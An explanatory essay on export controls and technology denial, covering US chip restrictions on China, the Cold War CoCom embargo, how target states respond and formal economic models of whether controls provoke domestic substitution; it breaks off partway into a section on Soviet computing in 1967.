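# How States Respond to Technology Denial, and Whether Controls Can Be Calibrated to Avoid Provoking Them

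## Technology denial and the ways a target state can respond

Technology denial is a policy of keeping a rival state from obtaining particular goods, tools or know-how. Governments pursue it mainly through export controls, which require sellers to get a licence, which officials often refuse, before shipping listed items to listed buyers or countries. The state that imposes the control is the sender, and the state that loses access is the target. The literature focuses mainly on the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc during the Cold War and on US restrictions on China since the late 2010s, which now centre on the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI).

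Merton, a US Foreign Service officer, dates peacetime controls to the US Export Control Act of 1949 in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* and quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1958 described them as a tool of economic warfare. Schelling saw their aim as reducing another country's military strength by enough to justify the losses to the country imposing them, including any loss of its own military strength. By that standard, a control that slows a rival's army may still not be worth imposing if the rival responds by building the technology itself, cutting off something the sender needs or arming faster. Merton adds that governments have seldom evaluated the effects of their controls rigorously.

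### How the controls work

The oldest tool is the item list. CoCom, the informal Western committee that coordinated controls on the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, met regularly in Paris to negotiate its lists. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of CoCom with today's controls, these ranged from computers and telecommunications systems to metalworking machinery. Such goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, keeps the modern American equivalent, the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a classification number, which together with the destination largely determines whether a seller needs a licence.

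A list of controlled items does not cover how buyers plan to use them, so officials also write rules about uses. For instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) required exporters who knew of a military end use in China to get a licence for certain goods that could otherwise go there without one.

The Entity List restricts exports by user, naming organisations that US officials believe are acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of doing so. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, sellers needed a licence to supply it with any item covered by US export regulations, and officials would review applications under a "presumption of denial". *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) also listed 68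 Huawei affiliates in 26 destinations, because BIS reasoned that Huawei would otherwise buy through them.

A listing does little if a foreign company can supply the same thing, so the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to some goods made abroad. Suppose Huawei designs a phone chip and a factory in Taiwan makes it using some American machines and software. International Trade Insights' *BIS Extends Huawei TGL While Also Restricting Supply of Foreign Produced Items* (2020) explains that, under a May 2020 amendment, the chip falls under US jurisdiction if its production involved any of more than thirty types of US technology or software and the maker knows it is going to Huawei. The factory then needs a US licence to deliver the chip, even though no American company has sold Huawei anything.

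Officials require a licence for chips above a performance threshold, which gives sellers a reason to design chips just below it. Officials can then change the threshold, as they did in October 2023. *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions*, a notice from the National Association of Manufacturers, explains that the revised rules looked only at computing power, to catch a wider range of chips. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how Nvidia then designed its H20 processor to fit within the American limits. The usual measure is total processing performance, the number of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Officials can apply the same measure to a whole data centre, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the current figure for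 sites that serve Chinese companies as 12 million.

Controls on chipmaking equipment restrict the means of making the denied good. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set thresholds for factories in China: logic chips with advanced (non-planar) transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working-memory chips at 18 nanometres or less, and storage chips with 128 layers or more. Anyone supplying a factory that crosses a threshold needs a licence. The rules also bar American engineers from helping such factories without a licence. In December 2024 the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) added controls on 24 types of machine, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI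 chips depend on.

### Why chips give the sender leverage

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, and some of them depend on very few suppliers. Supply is most concentrated in lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. *Balancing the Ledger*, a report by the think tank CSIS on the situation in late 2023, calls the Dutch hold on the most critical equipment a virtual monopoly. At that time, China's most advanced lithography maker had just announced machines for 28-nanometre chips, while the newest chips were at two to three nanometres (smaller numbers mark newer, denser generations). Japan has total or near monopolies in some other tools.

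The leading chip factories are also few, and Taiwan's TSMC is far ahead of the rest. By the time of the CSIS assessment, US-based firms no longer made the most advanced chips. This helps explain why Washington relies so heavily on rules that apply to foreign goods and on allies whose own controls are narrower.

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, makes this leverage valuable. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers through an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the finished model needs more arithmetic every time someone uses it. Customs officers can stop chips at a border, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy. However, Chinese companies can also rent chips located in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that legislators complained about this gap for years. BIS gave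 slowing China's development of advanced AI as one of two primary objectives for the December 2024 package.

### The controls in order

The United States mostly tightened its measures against China until the end of 2024. Since then it has both tightened and loosened them, sometimes within weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension of a rule that would have applied Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed organisations. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that advanced AI chips need a licence when the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) presents this as closing a gap, though Trump administration officials dispute that the gap existed. The lawyers in Liu's *What does Washington’s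 latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) see it as more a clarification than a new curb.

| Date | Measure | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–1994 | CoCom's common lists of dual-use technology denied to the Soviet bloc | Tighter | *Hard Then, Harder Now* |
| June 2007 | Licences for 31 categories of goods bound for military use in China; licence-free sales to vetted civilian buyers | Both | Bureau of Industry and Security |
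| May 2019 | Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List | Tighter | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| May 2020 | Foreign direct product rule extended to goods made abroad for Huawei | Tighter | International Trade Insights |
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips, supercomputer uses and chipmaking tools | Tighter | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | Wider chip controls, with computing power as the only test | Tighter | NAM |
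| December 2024 | More tools, high-bandwidth memory, 140 Entity List additions, two new foreign direct product rules | Tighter | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| January–May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips; from May, a policy of not enforcing it | Both | Morrison Foerster |
| April–August 2025 | Halt to H20 sales, then permission, then a 15 per cent fee on them | Both | Becher |
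| September–November 2025 | Affiliates rule, then its suspension for a year | Both | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-owned buyers outside China | Tighter, or a clarification | Tech Times |
| 9 November 2026 | Affiliates rule suspended for two more months | Looser | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 16 November 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips, in force from 19 November; licences for five more countries; formal end of most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly tighter | Morrison Foerster |

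### What a target can do

The least dramatic reply is acceptance. The target does without, or buys the weaker goods that the sender still permits.

Evasion means getting the denied goods despite the controls. CSIS collected examples: shell companies that change their names from one quarter to the next, extra chips attached to ordinary circuit boards, and precision parts shipped across the border marked as waste. Stockpiling is legal and depends on advance warning. Chinese chipmakers bought heavily from Dutch and Japanese toolmakers during the long period before those countries' controls took full effect.

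Indigenization means replacing foreign technology with domestic products and skills. It includes subsidies, research programmes and recruitment. CSIS reports that a Chinese scheme for attracting overseas specialists offers signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. Indigenization worries states that impose controls because its results can outlast the controls.

Retaliation means that the target responds to the control with measures that harm the sender. In May 2023, China barred operators of key infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, and two months later it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers need. Arms racing is an increase in military effort beyond what the state had already planned, in response to a rival's actions.

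In practice these responses overlap. In 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a seven-nanometre chip from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and many observers saw it as a triumph of indigenization. One of CSIS's sources instead attributed the chip to SMIC's continuing access to foreign machines. If so, the phone was at least as much evidence of stockpiling and gaps in the controls as of Chinese invention, and counting it as a domestic substitute prompted by the controls would overstate how much indigenization they caused.

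### Provocation and the missing comparison

Provocation is a costly response by the target that would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without the control. If R₁ is the target's effort under the control and R₀ is the effort it would have made without the control, provocation is R₁ − R₀. Analysts have to estimate R₀, the counterfactual, because nobody can observe it.

Comparing a target's effort before and after a control can overstate the response, because some of the increase may have happened anyway. In a hypothetical case, a government spends 100 on its chip industry before a control and 150 afterwards. If spending was already on course to reach 140, the control provoked only 10 of the 50 increase.

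China's first national chip fund shows that the worry is real. The government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, in September 2014, nearly five years before Huawei's listing and eight before the October 2022 controls. China's efforts to acquire foreign technology began even earlier. CSIS cites an estimate that the number of its "technology extractors", such as joint ventures and local content requirements that draw know-how out of foreign firms, rose from 53 to 339 in the decade after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. American officials emphasize this history, and the December 2024 announcement describes self-sufficiency in chips as Beijing's own long-standing project.

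The dates do not settle the matter, though. China was already under American controls in 2014, including the 2007 rule, and a government may start developing substitutes because it expects future restrictions. Hu Qili, then minister of information industry, had also made a case for buying abroad in 2000, arguing that a domestic chip industry developed behind closed doors could never establish itself. Controls may have weakened people who agreed with him. If so, provocation would show less in whether China subsidises chips than in how much and how fast it spends, and in how readily Chinese companies turn to domestic suppliers they used to avoid.

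How hard R₀ is to estimate depends on the response. For retaliation, timing often makes it easier. BIS announced its package on 2 December 2024, and Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) records that by the next day China had announced a ban in principle on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to American buyers. It is hard to believe that the ban would have come that week without the package. R₀ is hardest to estimate for arms racing, because military budgets have many causes and governments hide the programmes that matter most. Both sides also have reasons to distort the estimate, because a target that exaggerates its reaction may deter the next control, and a sender that denies any reaction may find the next control easier to defend.

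### Four dials

A sender calibrates a control by choosing its breadth, strictness, timing and predictability, and the assurances that accompany it, so that it denies the target the technology that matters with as little provocation as possible.

Breadth is how many items, buyers, uses and countries the control covers. The narrowing of the 2007 rule is unusually well documented. BIS had proposed to cover 47 categories of goods. After 57 public comments, it assessed how useful the goods in each category were to a military, how easily China could get them elsewhere and how much of them American firms sold there. Military usefulness counted most, and production inside China counted for more than supply from countries that cooperated with the US on export controls. BIS dropped categories of goods that were easy to get elsewhere, sold in volume and of little military use, which left 31. The Biden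 administration also aimed to keep controls narrow, under the slogan of a "small yard" with a "high fence." *Hard Then, Harder Now* warns that such controls tend to expand, as CoCom's did.

Strictness is how hard it is to get a licence for something the control covers. In October 2022 BIS set a presumption of denial for advanced factories under Chinese ownership, and case-by-case review for factories in China owned by multinationals. A licence for the same machine could therefore be easier or harder to get depending on who owned the factory.

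Controls are predictable when the target state and its companies can tell what the rules will be next year. The H20 went from forbidden to permitted to subject to a fee in about four months, and the AI Diffusion Rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for a year and a half. When the rules are this uncertain, even a company that would rather buy American has reason to line up a domestic supplier. But advance notice gives companies time to stockpile, which makes the denial less effective. The 2022 equipment controls took effect on the day that BIS filed them.

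Assurance is a believable promise that the sender will show restraint if the target does. On 9 November 2026, the day its suspension of the affiliates rule was due to expire, the US extended it by two months. China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American organisations by two months the same day, according to *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), from Xinhua, the state news agency. Later that month, the ministry kept its minerals ban on hold until 27 January 2027, as *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports, even though the foreign ministry had just denounced the American remote-access rule as contrary to the two sides' understandings. Each government is therefore holding back some measures while the other does. But two-month promises give little assurance to a planner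 deciding whether to build a chip factory that will take years.

Assurance also depends on whether the target can get a control lifted. The committee that runs the Entity List adds an organisation by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so a company that changes its conduct cannot count on relief. The prospect of relief also depends on a control's purpose. The stated objectives of the December 2024 package were slowing China's military AI and "impairing the PRC's development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". It is hard to see how China could earn relief from a control with the second aim without giving up on its own chip industry.

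## Formal models: when denial makes a target build its own technology

A formal model is a simplified world written in equations. The modeller decides who the players are, what each wants and knows, and in what order they move, then works out what each would do. Models suit the study of provocation because the modeller can run the same target state with a control and without one, and so knows both R₁ and R₀, though only within the model. A model can show that a calculating government would build its own chip industry under certain conditions, and it can show that a plausible argument does not follow. Other kinds of evidence are needed to tell whether those conditions hold in Beijing. Some economists fit their models to trade data and get answers in percentages, but trade data do not record how much a government values security, so the modeller has to infer or assume it.

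### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers. A state is planning ten years ahead. Foreign chips are worth 30 to it in each year it can buy them, and chips from its own factories would be worth 20 a year. The factories cost 100 to build. The planners expect the sender to cut off access in a share p of the ten years.

If the state does not build, it gets 300 × (1 − p). If it builds, it buys foreign chips when it can and uses its own in the cut years, so it gets 300 × (1 − p) + 200p − 100. Building therefore adds 200p − 100, which is positive when p is above 0.5. A state that expects to lose access for six of the ten years should build, but one that expects to lose it for four should not.

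Now suppose the sender keeps selling a degraded chip, worth 12, in the cut years. Domestic chips then add only 8 in each of those years, and building is worth 80p − 100. The state loses at least 20 by building, even if the cuts last all ten years.

States also want chip factories for reasons largely unrelated to the yearly value of chips. An army, for example, may want a supplier that no foreign government can cut off. If the state values having its own capacity at 60, building is worth 80p − 40 when degraded chips are on sale, so it is worthwhile again once p is above 0.5.

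| When building pays | Nothing on sale in cut years | Degraded chips on sale in cut years |
|---|---|---|
| No security value | p above 0.5 | Never |
| Security value of 60 | p above 0.2 | p above 0.5 |

In these calculations, a target's decision to build depends on the access it expects, not on the rule in force today. A state with full access this year will build if it expects to lose access for most of the decade, and a state under a ban will wait if it expects the ban to end in two years. Loosening a control therefore discourages building only if it changes what planners expect. A sender that bans a chip in April and permits it in August may leave p unchanged or raise it.

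The severity of a control is also a poor guide to how much it provokes. In the simplest case, with no degraded chips and no security value, a control that raises p from 0.6 to 0.9 provokes nothing, because the state was going to build anyway. A milder control that raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 provokes the whole 100. Estimating what the October 2022 controls provoked therefore requires knowing what Chinese planners already expected in September.

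The example treats the state as a single decision-maker, takes p as given and assumes that domestic chips are equally good no matter how many companies use them. Economists have built models without these simplifications.

### Companies and the state count different things

A chip company would leave the 60 out of its accounts, because nobody pays it for making the country harder to pressure. *Power and Resilience* (Kooi 2024) builds a theory of national security policy on this gap. Rival states bargain over something they both want, knowing that a conflict would hurt them both. The state that would lose less from the conflict can hold out for better terms, so resilience is a source of bargaining power. Private firms make many of the decisions that affect a country's resilience, such as where to build a factory or whom to buy from. But there is no market for bargaining power, so firms supply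 too little of it. Kooi calls this a national security externality, meaning an effect on the country that the firm causing it has no reason to consider.

In the worked example, if degraded chips are on sale and p is 0.75, a company that builds the factories loses 40. The state also counts the 60, so it comes out 20 ahead. Any subsidy between 40 and 60 gets the factories built and leaves the state better off.

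Kooi finds that the best subsidies go to equipment whose price would rise most in a conflict, and simulates a war over Taiwan to identify the industries involved. If only trade between Taiwan and the United States collapses, semiconductors are the most valuable sector for extra American investment, because other industries cannot easily replace chips as inputs, chip buyers have trouble switching between source countries, and a large part of American chip imports comes from Taiwan. Kooi's analysis covers the United States, but a Chinese planner who expected to lose foreign chips could make nearly the same argument.

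Kooi also concludes that a state that wants to make its adversary less resilient should trade freely in peacetime and threaten to raise barriers in a conflict, so that the adversary has more to lose. Kooi's example is Russia selling gas cheaply so that Germany invests in industries that depend on it. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) describes a 2024 model by Becko and O'Connor with a similar logic, in which a country uses its peacetime trade and industrial policies to influence the terms on which an adversary will have to trade in a later conflict. By this reasoning, a sender that cuts off chips today uses up its leverage early and gives the target years to adapt.

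That conclusion depends on the goods being harmless until the conflict starts. In Kooi's main model, a conflict is a loss of income, and selling to the adversary beforehand does not strengthen its army. This may be a fair description of gas, but it is a bad one of AI chips if they help a military design weapons or analyse intelligence as soon as they arrive. The case for denying chips before a conflict rests on what they do in peacetime, and analysts can at least try to measure the size of that effect.

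### Expecting pressure

Most of the models treat the target as a state that fears pressure and prepares for it. The fullest treatment is by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their basic model, one powerful country, the hegemon, sells a service that firms everywhere use, and every other country has a domestic alternative. They have payment systems in mind, though they say the insights extend to other sectors with economies of scale. The hegemon's service improves as more firms around the world use it, and the alternative improves as more domestic firms use it.

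The game has three steps. First, every government sets taxes and subsidies for its own firms. Next, the hegemon tells each foreign firm to hand over money and change what it buys or lose access to the service. Last, firms produce and people consume. A firm accepts these terms if it ends up no worse off than it would be without the service, so the hegemon can take the entire difference between the firm's profits with the service and without it.

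A government that anticipates this knows that its firms will earn only their fallback profits whatever happens, so it tries to raise those profits as much as it can. Buying the hegemon's service brings the country no net gain, because the hegemon takes it all. It also keeps the domestic alternative from improving. The government's best policy is to ban the foreign service outright and subsidise the domestic one. The best subsidy is ξ/(1 + ξ) of the price, where ξ measures how strongly productivity rises with use. If ξ is 0.25, the subsidy is a fifth of the price.

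Clayton and colleagues also solve the model with no hegemon. In that case, governments do not restrict the foreign service, but they still subsidise the home alternative at the same rate to capture economies of scale. In the basic model, then, the expectation of coercion adds the ban but does not change the rate of subsidy. Orders to stop buying foreign chips might therefore be better evidence of provocation in China than the size of the Big Fund, which a government could have set up for ordinary industrial reasons.

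Kooi disagrees with Clayton and colleagues about imports, arguing that a government that wants domestic capacity should subsidise it and has no reason to restrict trade to protect it. In Kooi's model the home product improves through investment, which a government can pay for directly. Clayton and colleagues assume that it improves through use, so firms that buy abroad do not help to improve it. In the worked example, suppose domestic chips reach a value of 20 only if companies use them in all ten years. Building then means giving up foreign chips altogether, which leaves 200 − 100 = 100, and that beats 300 × (1 − p) only when p is above two-thirds. A state that has to give up foreign chips therefore needs more reason to expect denial before it builds. But if the sender also takes the gains from trade in the years when it does sell, foreign chips are worth less to the state and the threshold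 falls.

Each country that withdraws makes the hegemon's service less useful to the rest, who then have less reason to stay. All of them would do better in a world without coercion or defences against it. The hegemon loses too, and it can gain by committing in advance to demand less, for example through an international organisation. Other countries then keep some of the benefits of trade and stay in the network. This is a formal argument that assurance serves the sender's own interest.

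Power in the model also rises steeply near monopoly. The economists point out that controlling 95 per cent of an input gives much more power than controlling 85 per cent, because the extra tenth of supply available elsewhere gives a medium-sized country a workable alternative. A target can therefore gain a lot of security by diversifying a little at the right chokepoint. A sender can lose much of its leverage to a few new suppliers, so it has reason not to use a strong position so often that others look for them.

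The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the hegemon can take nearly all the gains from trade, which is why the economists describe complete separation as an extreme case and expect only a tendency towards it in general. The second is that the hegemon wants customers. It threatens to cut firms off so that they will pay, and when everyone behaves as the model predicts, it never does. Washington, by contrast, has blocked the sale of many chips to China. The target still has an incentive to improve its fallback, but a promise of restraint is worth little to it unless the sender is willing to resume sales.

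A target that is much smaller than the sender may react less predictably. Becko and O'Connor's *Strategic Resilience* models how a small country should prepare for a larger partner that uses trade taxes to extract concessions. The best preparation depends on how strongly the two disagree about those concessions. At moderately low disagreement, the small country subsidises equipment that would be useful if trade stopped. At moderately high disagreement, it spends more, at real economic cost, and this prevents the coercion. But when the two disagree very strongly, it goes back to subsidies that only improve the prices at which it trades. For a small country, then, more hostility does not always lead to more self-reliance. China is large, so the finding is mainly a reason not to assume that self-reliance rises steadily with hostility.

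The models so far assume a government that looks ahead. A companion paper, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), studies a government that does nothing in advance, and finds that the sender can then shrink the alternative. Its example is the United States pressing firms in a small European country to drop Huawei's equipment. Each firm that gives in makes the equipment a little less useful to the others, who then give in more easily, but no single firm takes this effect into account. The economists admit that a passive government is a strong assumption, because it rules out defensive policies. Whether pressure suppresses or speeds up a rival technology may thus depend on whether the target's government moves first. China's did, at least in the sense that it was funding its chip industry years before Huawei's listing.

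### How a ban lets new suppliers in

Park (2021), in *A Model of the Chip War*, describes a market in which the company with the best technology supplies two customers. Two potential competitors have similar but worse technology, and could partly catch up if someone paid for the investment. Before any sanction, they stay out of the market because the leading supplier can always undercut them, so they would never recover their investment. A customer can still use them as a threat to get a lower price if they are not too far behind.

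Then the supplier's government temporarily bans sales to one of the customers, and the supplier can no longer undercut competitors there. The customer needs the input, so it pays a competitor to upgrade and adjusts its own production to the competitor's lower-quality input. When the ban ends, the customer has already spent that money. The old supplier has to win the customer back on price, against a competitor it did not face before. Park finds that the supplier can earn less than it did before the ban, while its customers earn more.

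Park based the model on Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea. By Park's account, the restrictions helped Korean firms get the materials from new entrants and weakened Japan's monopoly. To prevent this, a government has to keep out every firm that could enter the market, either through deals between its own company and the competitors or by persuading other governments to join the restrictions. Persuading other governments is expensive, because the government has to compensate allies whose firms give up sales, and it raises tensions.

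Park's result holds only if competitors are close enough behind the leader for their products to be worth buying. Otherwise, the customer goes without. Bans should therefore draw in new suppliers of chemicals and older machines much sooner than new suppliers of extreme ultraviolet lithography, where ASML has no rival. Park's model has no government on the target's side, though, and a state that covers the losses can keep a backward supplier alive until it improves. Park also assumes that the leading supplier has no production costs, which means it does not look for new customers when it loses one, and concedes that this is a big assumption. A supplier with plenty of other buyers would suffer less from the ban but would still face the new competitor afterwards.

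### Too strict and too lax

If stricter controls speed up the target's own innovation, a sender may do best with controls that are less than maximally strict. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI through chips, cites a game in which overly strict controls speed up the rival's innovation and lax ones encourage circumvention. The game comes from *Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (Yoon, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

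Liu, Liu and colleagues found a surge in Chinese patent applications related to restricted products, which supports the first half of the result. But moderation is the best policy only if the extra innovation grows fast enough, as controls tighten, to cancel the extra denial. If Chinese companies would have innovated at full speed anyway, the sender should choose the strictest control it can enforce. So the case for moderation depends on R₀.

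Strict controls may also invite circumvention. Hwang (2026), in *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, argues from general trade economics that smuggling becomes more profitable as the gap widens between a chip's price at home and its price in the restricted market. The piece is a forum post with no formal model, but its logic is standard. It is also compatible with the claim that lax controls invite circumvention, because a government that bans a great deal but checks very little makes smuggling both profitable and easy.

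Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, treat the strictness of export controls as a tax on exports and ask how high it should be. In their example, of each dollar of American chips sold to China, roughly 20 cents' worth goes to the Chinese military and roughly 10 cents' worth returns to the United States inside electronics. The tax should be higher when military tension is high and lower when the target can easily switch to home-made chips, because then the tax achieves little. Governments that have no finer instrument use a ban as a crude substitute when the ideal tax is high enough. In a larger model fitted to a possible conflict between the two countries, running down stockpiles doubles the effect of trade policy, and shipping goods through third countries halves it. American export policy is less powerful than China's on its own, but much more powerful when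 the whole Western coalition joins in.

That formula treats the ease of switching as fixed. In Park's model and Clayton and colleagues' model, denial makes switching easier over time by funding the competitor or improving the home product. Together, the formula and these models imply that a control set at the right level this year can lower the best level of control five years later.

Under Schelling's test, the harm to the rival's military must justify the sender's own losses. Let D be the strength a control denies the target, B the strength the target regains by building, arming or finding other suppliers, and C the sender's losses, all in the same units. The control is worth imposing if D − B is greater than C. The denial usually comes first and the rebuilding later, so the same control can pass over three years and fail over fifteen. Disagreements about chip controls are often about which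 of those periods matters.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, a state tries to make itself safer, and its rival's response leaves both in more danger. The term usually refers to arms, but Mayer and colleagues find a security dilemma in trade.

In one model, two countries have a dispute that both leaders would rather settle than fight over. Each leader privately knows how much their country would lose from a war. Both announce their expected losses, and the one who announces the larger loss makes a concession in return for peace. Each therefore has a reason to understate the loss. If both understate it too much, the talks fail and war follows. Trade increases what both sides would lose from a war, so it makes a settlement more likely. It also weakens the bargaining position of whichever side depends on it more.

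The economists fit this model to trade between the United States and China from 1995 to 2020. In the mid-1990s China was conceding the equivalent of 0.2 per cent of American consumption to keep the peace. The concession shrank as the United States came to rely on Chinese goods, and by 2015 it was gone. American tariffs would restore some of the United States' bargaining power, but they would also raise the risk of war by leaving both countries with less to lose from one. Counting both effects, the best American tariff on Chinese goods is 8 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if the government ignores geopolitics. The 13 per cent tariff becomes the best choice only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully falls below 60 per cent.

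These are tariffs on imports, and the effect of an export control could differ in size, but the mechanism should still apply. If China cannot buy the best chips made in Taiwan, it has fewer chips to lose in a war over Taiwan, and fewer still if it has built a good domestic substitute. The model cannot capture mistrust caused by the control itself, because it treats disputes as arising from outside.

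Economic separation may make war less likely. In the model by Besancenot and Vranceanu that ESSEC's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest* describes, a country that may face an attack first reduces its dependence on the attacker. Resisting would then cost it less, so its threat to resist becomes believable and the attacker may hold back. This works only when the two economies are moderately integrated, and it assumes that both sides know each other's costs. The defender in this model reduces its own dependence, whereas an American chip control reduces China's dependence on American and Taiwanese technology. If China is the likelier attacker, the control removes a reason for it to hold back. The sender has to weigh that against whatever the control takes away from China's military.

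### What evidence could test the models

| Source | Assumption that carries the result | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Planners act on the denial they expect over many years | Building that starts before the controls, and continues when the sender relaxes them |
| Kooi | Firms gain nothing from making their country resilient | Firms that keep buying foreign goods until the state pays or orders them to stop |
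| Clayton and colleagues | The home product improves with use, and the sender takes most of the gains from trade | Restrictions on foreign purchases that follow threats, and faster progress where domestic use is higher |
| Park | Competitors are close behind, and the leader cannot undercut them during a ban | Entry where the technical gap is small, and customers who stay with the new supplier afterwards |
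| Yoon and colleagues | The rival's innovation depends on how strict the control is | More innovation in strictly controlled products than in similar uncontrolled ones |
| Mayer and colleagues | Leaders in a crisis weigh the trade they would lose | Records of leaders' reasoning in past crises |

Company data can test several of these. Patents, purchases and supplier lists show what firms did, and comparing those firms with ones the controls did not affect gives an estimate of what they would have done otherwise. The security value in the worked example is much harder to measure, because a state can always describe an ordinary subsidy as a matter of survival. p is also much harder to measure, because trade statistics don't show what planners expected and a government has reasons to hide it while the rivalry lasts. The best evidence comes from a target whose internal papers historians can now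 read.

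## Archival history: the Soviet Union under CoCom

The Soviet Union was under Western export controls for more than forty years, and historians can now read some of what its officials wrote to one another about catching up. This lets them check, as nobody yet can for China, whether planners changed course when the West tightened or loosened a control, and what other pressures they faced at the time.

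### How CoCom worked

CoCom was a gentlemen's agreement with no treaty behind it, because several governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. By 1989 its seventeen members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Marks, in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, explains that members had to agree unanimously before any could sell a controlled item to the Soviet bloc. Each therefore had a veto, and the United States used its veto most. It also kept a longer control list of its own. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, a master's thesis on Soviet computer policy, reports that in 1968 the American list had 1,300 categories that CoCom's did not, and that Eastern Europe could readily get goods in 1,100 of them from America's allies.

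A CoCom member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception, arguing that the item had lost its military value or that the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* puts the number of exceptions in the thousands each year during the détente of the 1970s. Permission could come with conditions. A company selling a large computer might have to cap its capacity, restrict where the buyer installed it, collect reports on how the buyer used processor time, and station its own staff on site to give training and keep watch.

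CoCom's control lists shrank as well as grew. The West began in 1949 with a near-total embargo. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War, Washington organised an even stricter embargo against China, known as ChinCom, which became part of CoCom in 1957. By the 1960s members had settled on a narrower list of militarily significant goods, which they enforced reasonably well. Congress loosened American law again in 1969.

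In 1976 the Bucy Report, written for the Pentagon, argued that the United States should focus its export controls less on finished products and more on the know-how and machinery for making them. Because the same know-how serves civilian and military factories, this seemingly narrower aim gave officials reasons to control more. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its allies to restrict even personal computers in ordinary commercial use. Presidents also tightened and loosened licensing to punish or reward Soviet conduct. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study for US policymakers, Congress cut the controls back in 1988, and CoCom removed its controls on most personal computers in 1990.

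### Spying, smuggling and copying

The KGB set up a technology branch called Directorate T in 1963, partly to improve Soviet production of integrated circuits. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were collecting foreign technology. In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave the West internal papers on the results. An expert panel described them in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987). Between 1976 and 1980, collectors met more than 3,500 requests from twelve industrial ministries, about half of the total. Intelligence services met 60 to 70 per cent of these. Two defence ministries estimated that the material had saved them research worth $800 million. The panel warned that the officials who wrote the papers had an interest in exaggerating to their superiors.

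About 70 per cent of the acquired items were subject to Western export controls. The share was about the same in 1981–85, when the controls were stricter. This suggests that tightening them did little to stop acquisitions, though a longer control list would by itself have raised the share. The panel judged that the most valuable channel for the Soviet military was espionage, which export controls do not prevent.

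The other main channel was diversion, in which a middleman buys goods legally and ships them on to a forbidden destination. One West German dealer, who reportedly ran more than 75 front companies at one point, tried in 1983 to send the Soviet Union seven VAX computers, an American model useful for designing chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment. By 1990 diversions and legal purchases in countries outside CoCom accounted for most of the successful acquisitions.

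Soviet officials often made poor use of the technology they obtained. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer, and ministries asking several intelligence agencies for identical machines.

Having a sample of a product was not enough to reproduce it. The National Academies panel pointed out that copying a dense chip depends more on the factory than on the features visible in the chip. Even with full documentation, American companies needed great care and considerable time to reproduce their own products in new plants abroad. A few smuggled units of most products therefore mattered little. The exception was what the Bucy Report called keystone equipment, the machines that make other things. In the 1970s, for example, the Nixon administration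 allowed an American company to sell the Soviet Union precision grinders for ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

### The decision of December 1967

IBM's System/360, launched in the mid-1960s, was a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Most Soviet computers could not run one another's programs, and there were far fewer of them. Cappiello cites figures showing that IBM was installing over 1,200 System/360s a month in 1967, while Soviet industry built 5,800 computers of all kinds between 1966 and 1970, equal to about five months of IBM installations at that rate.

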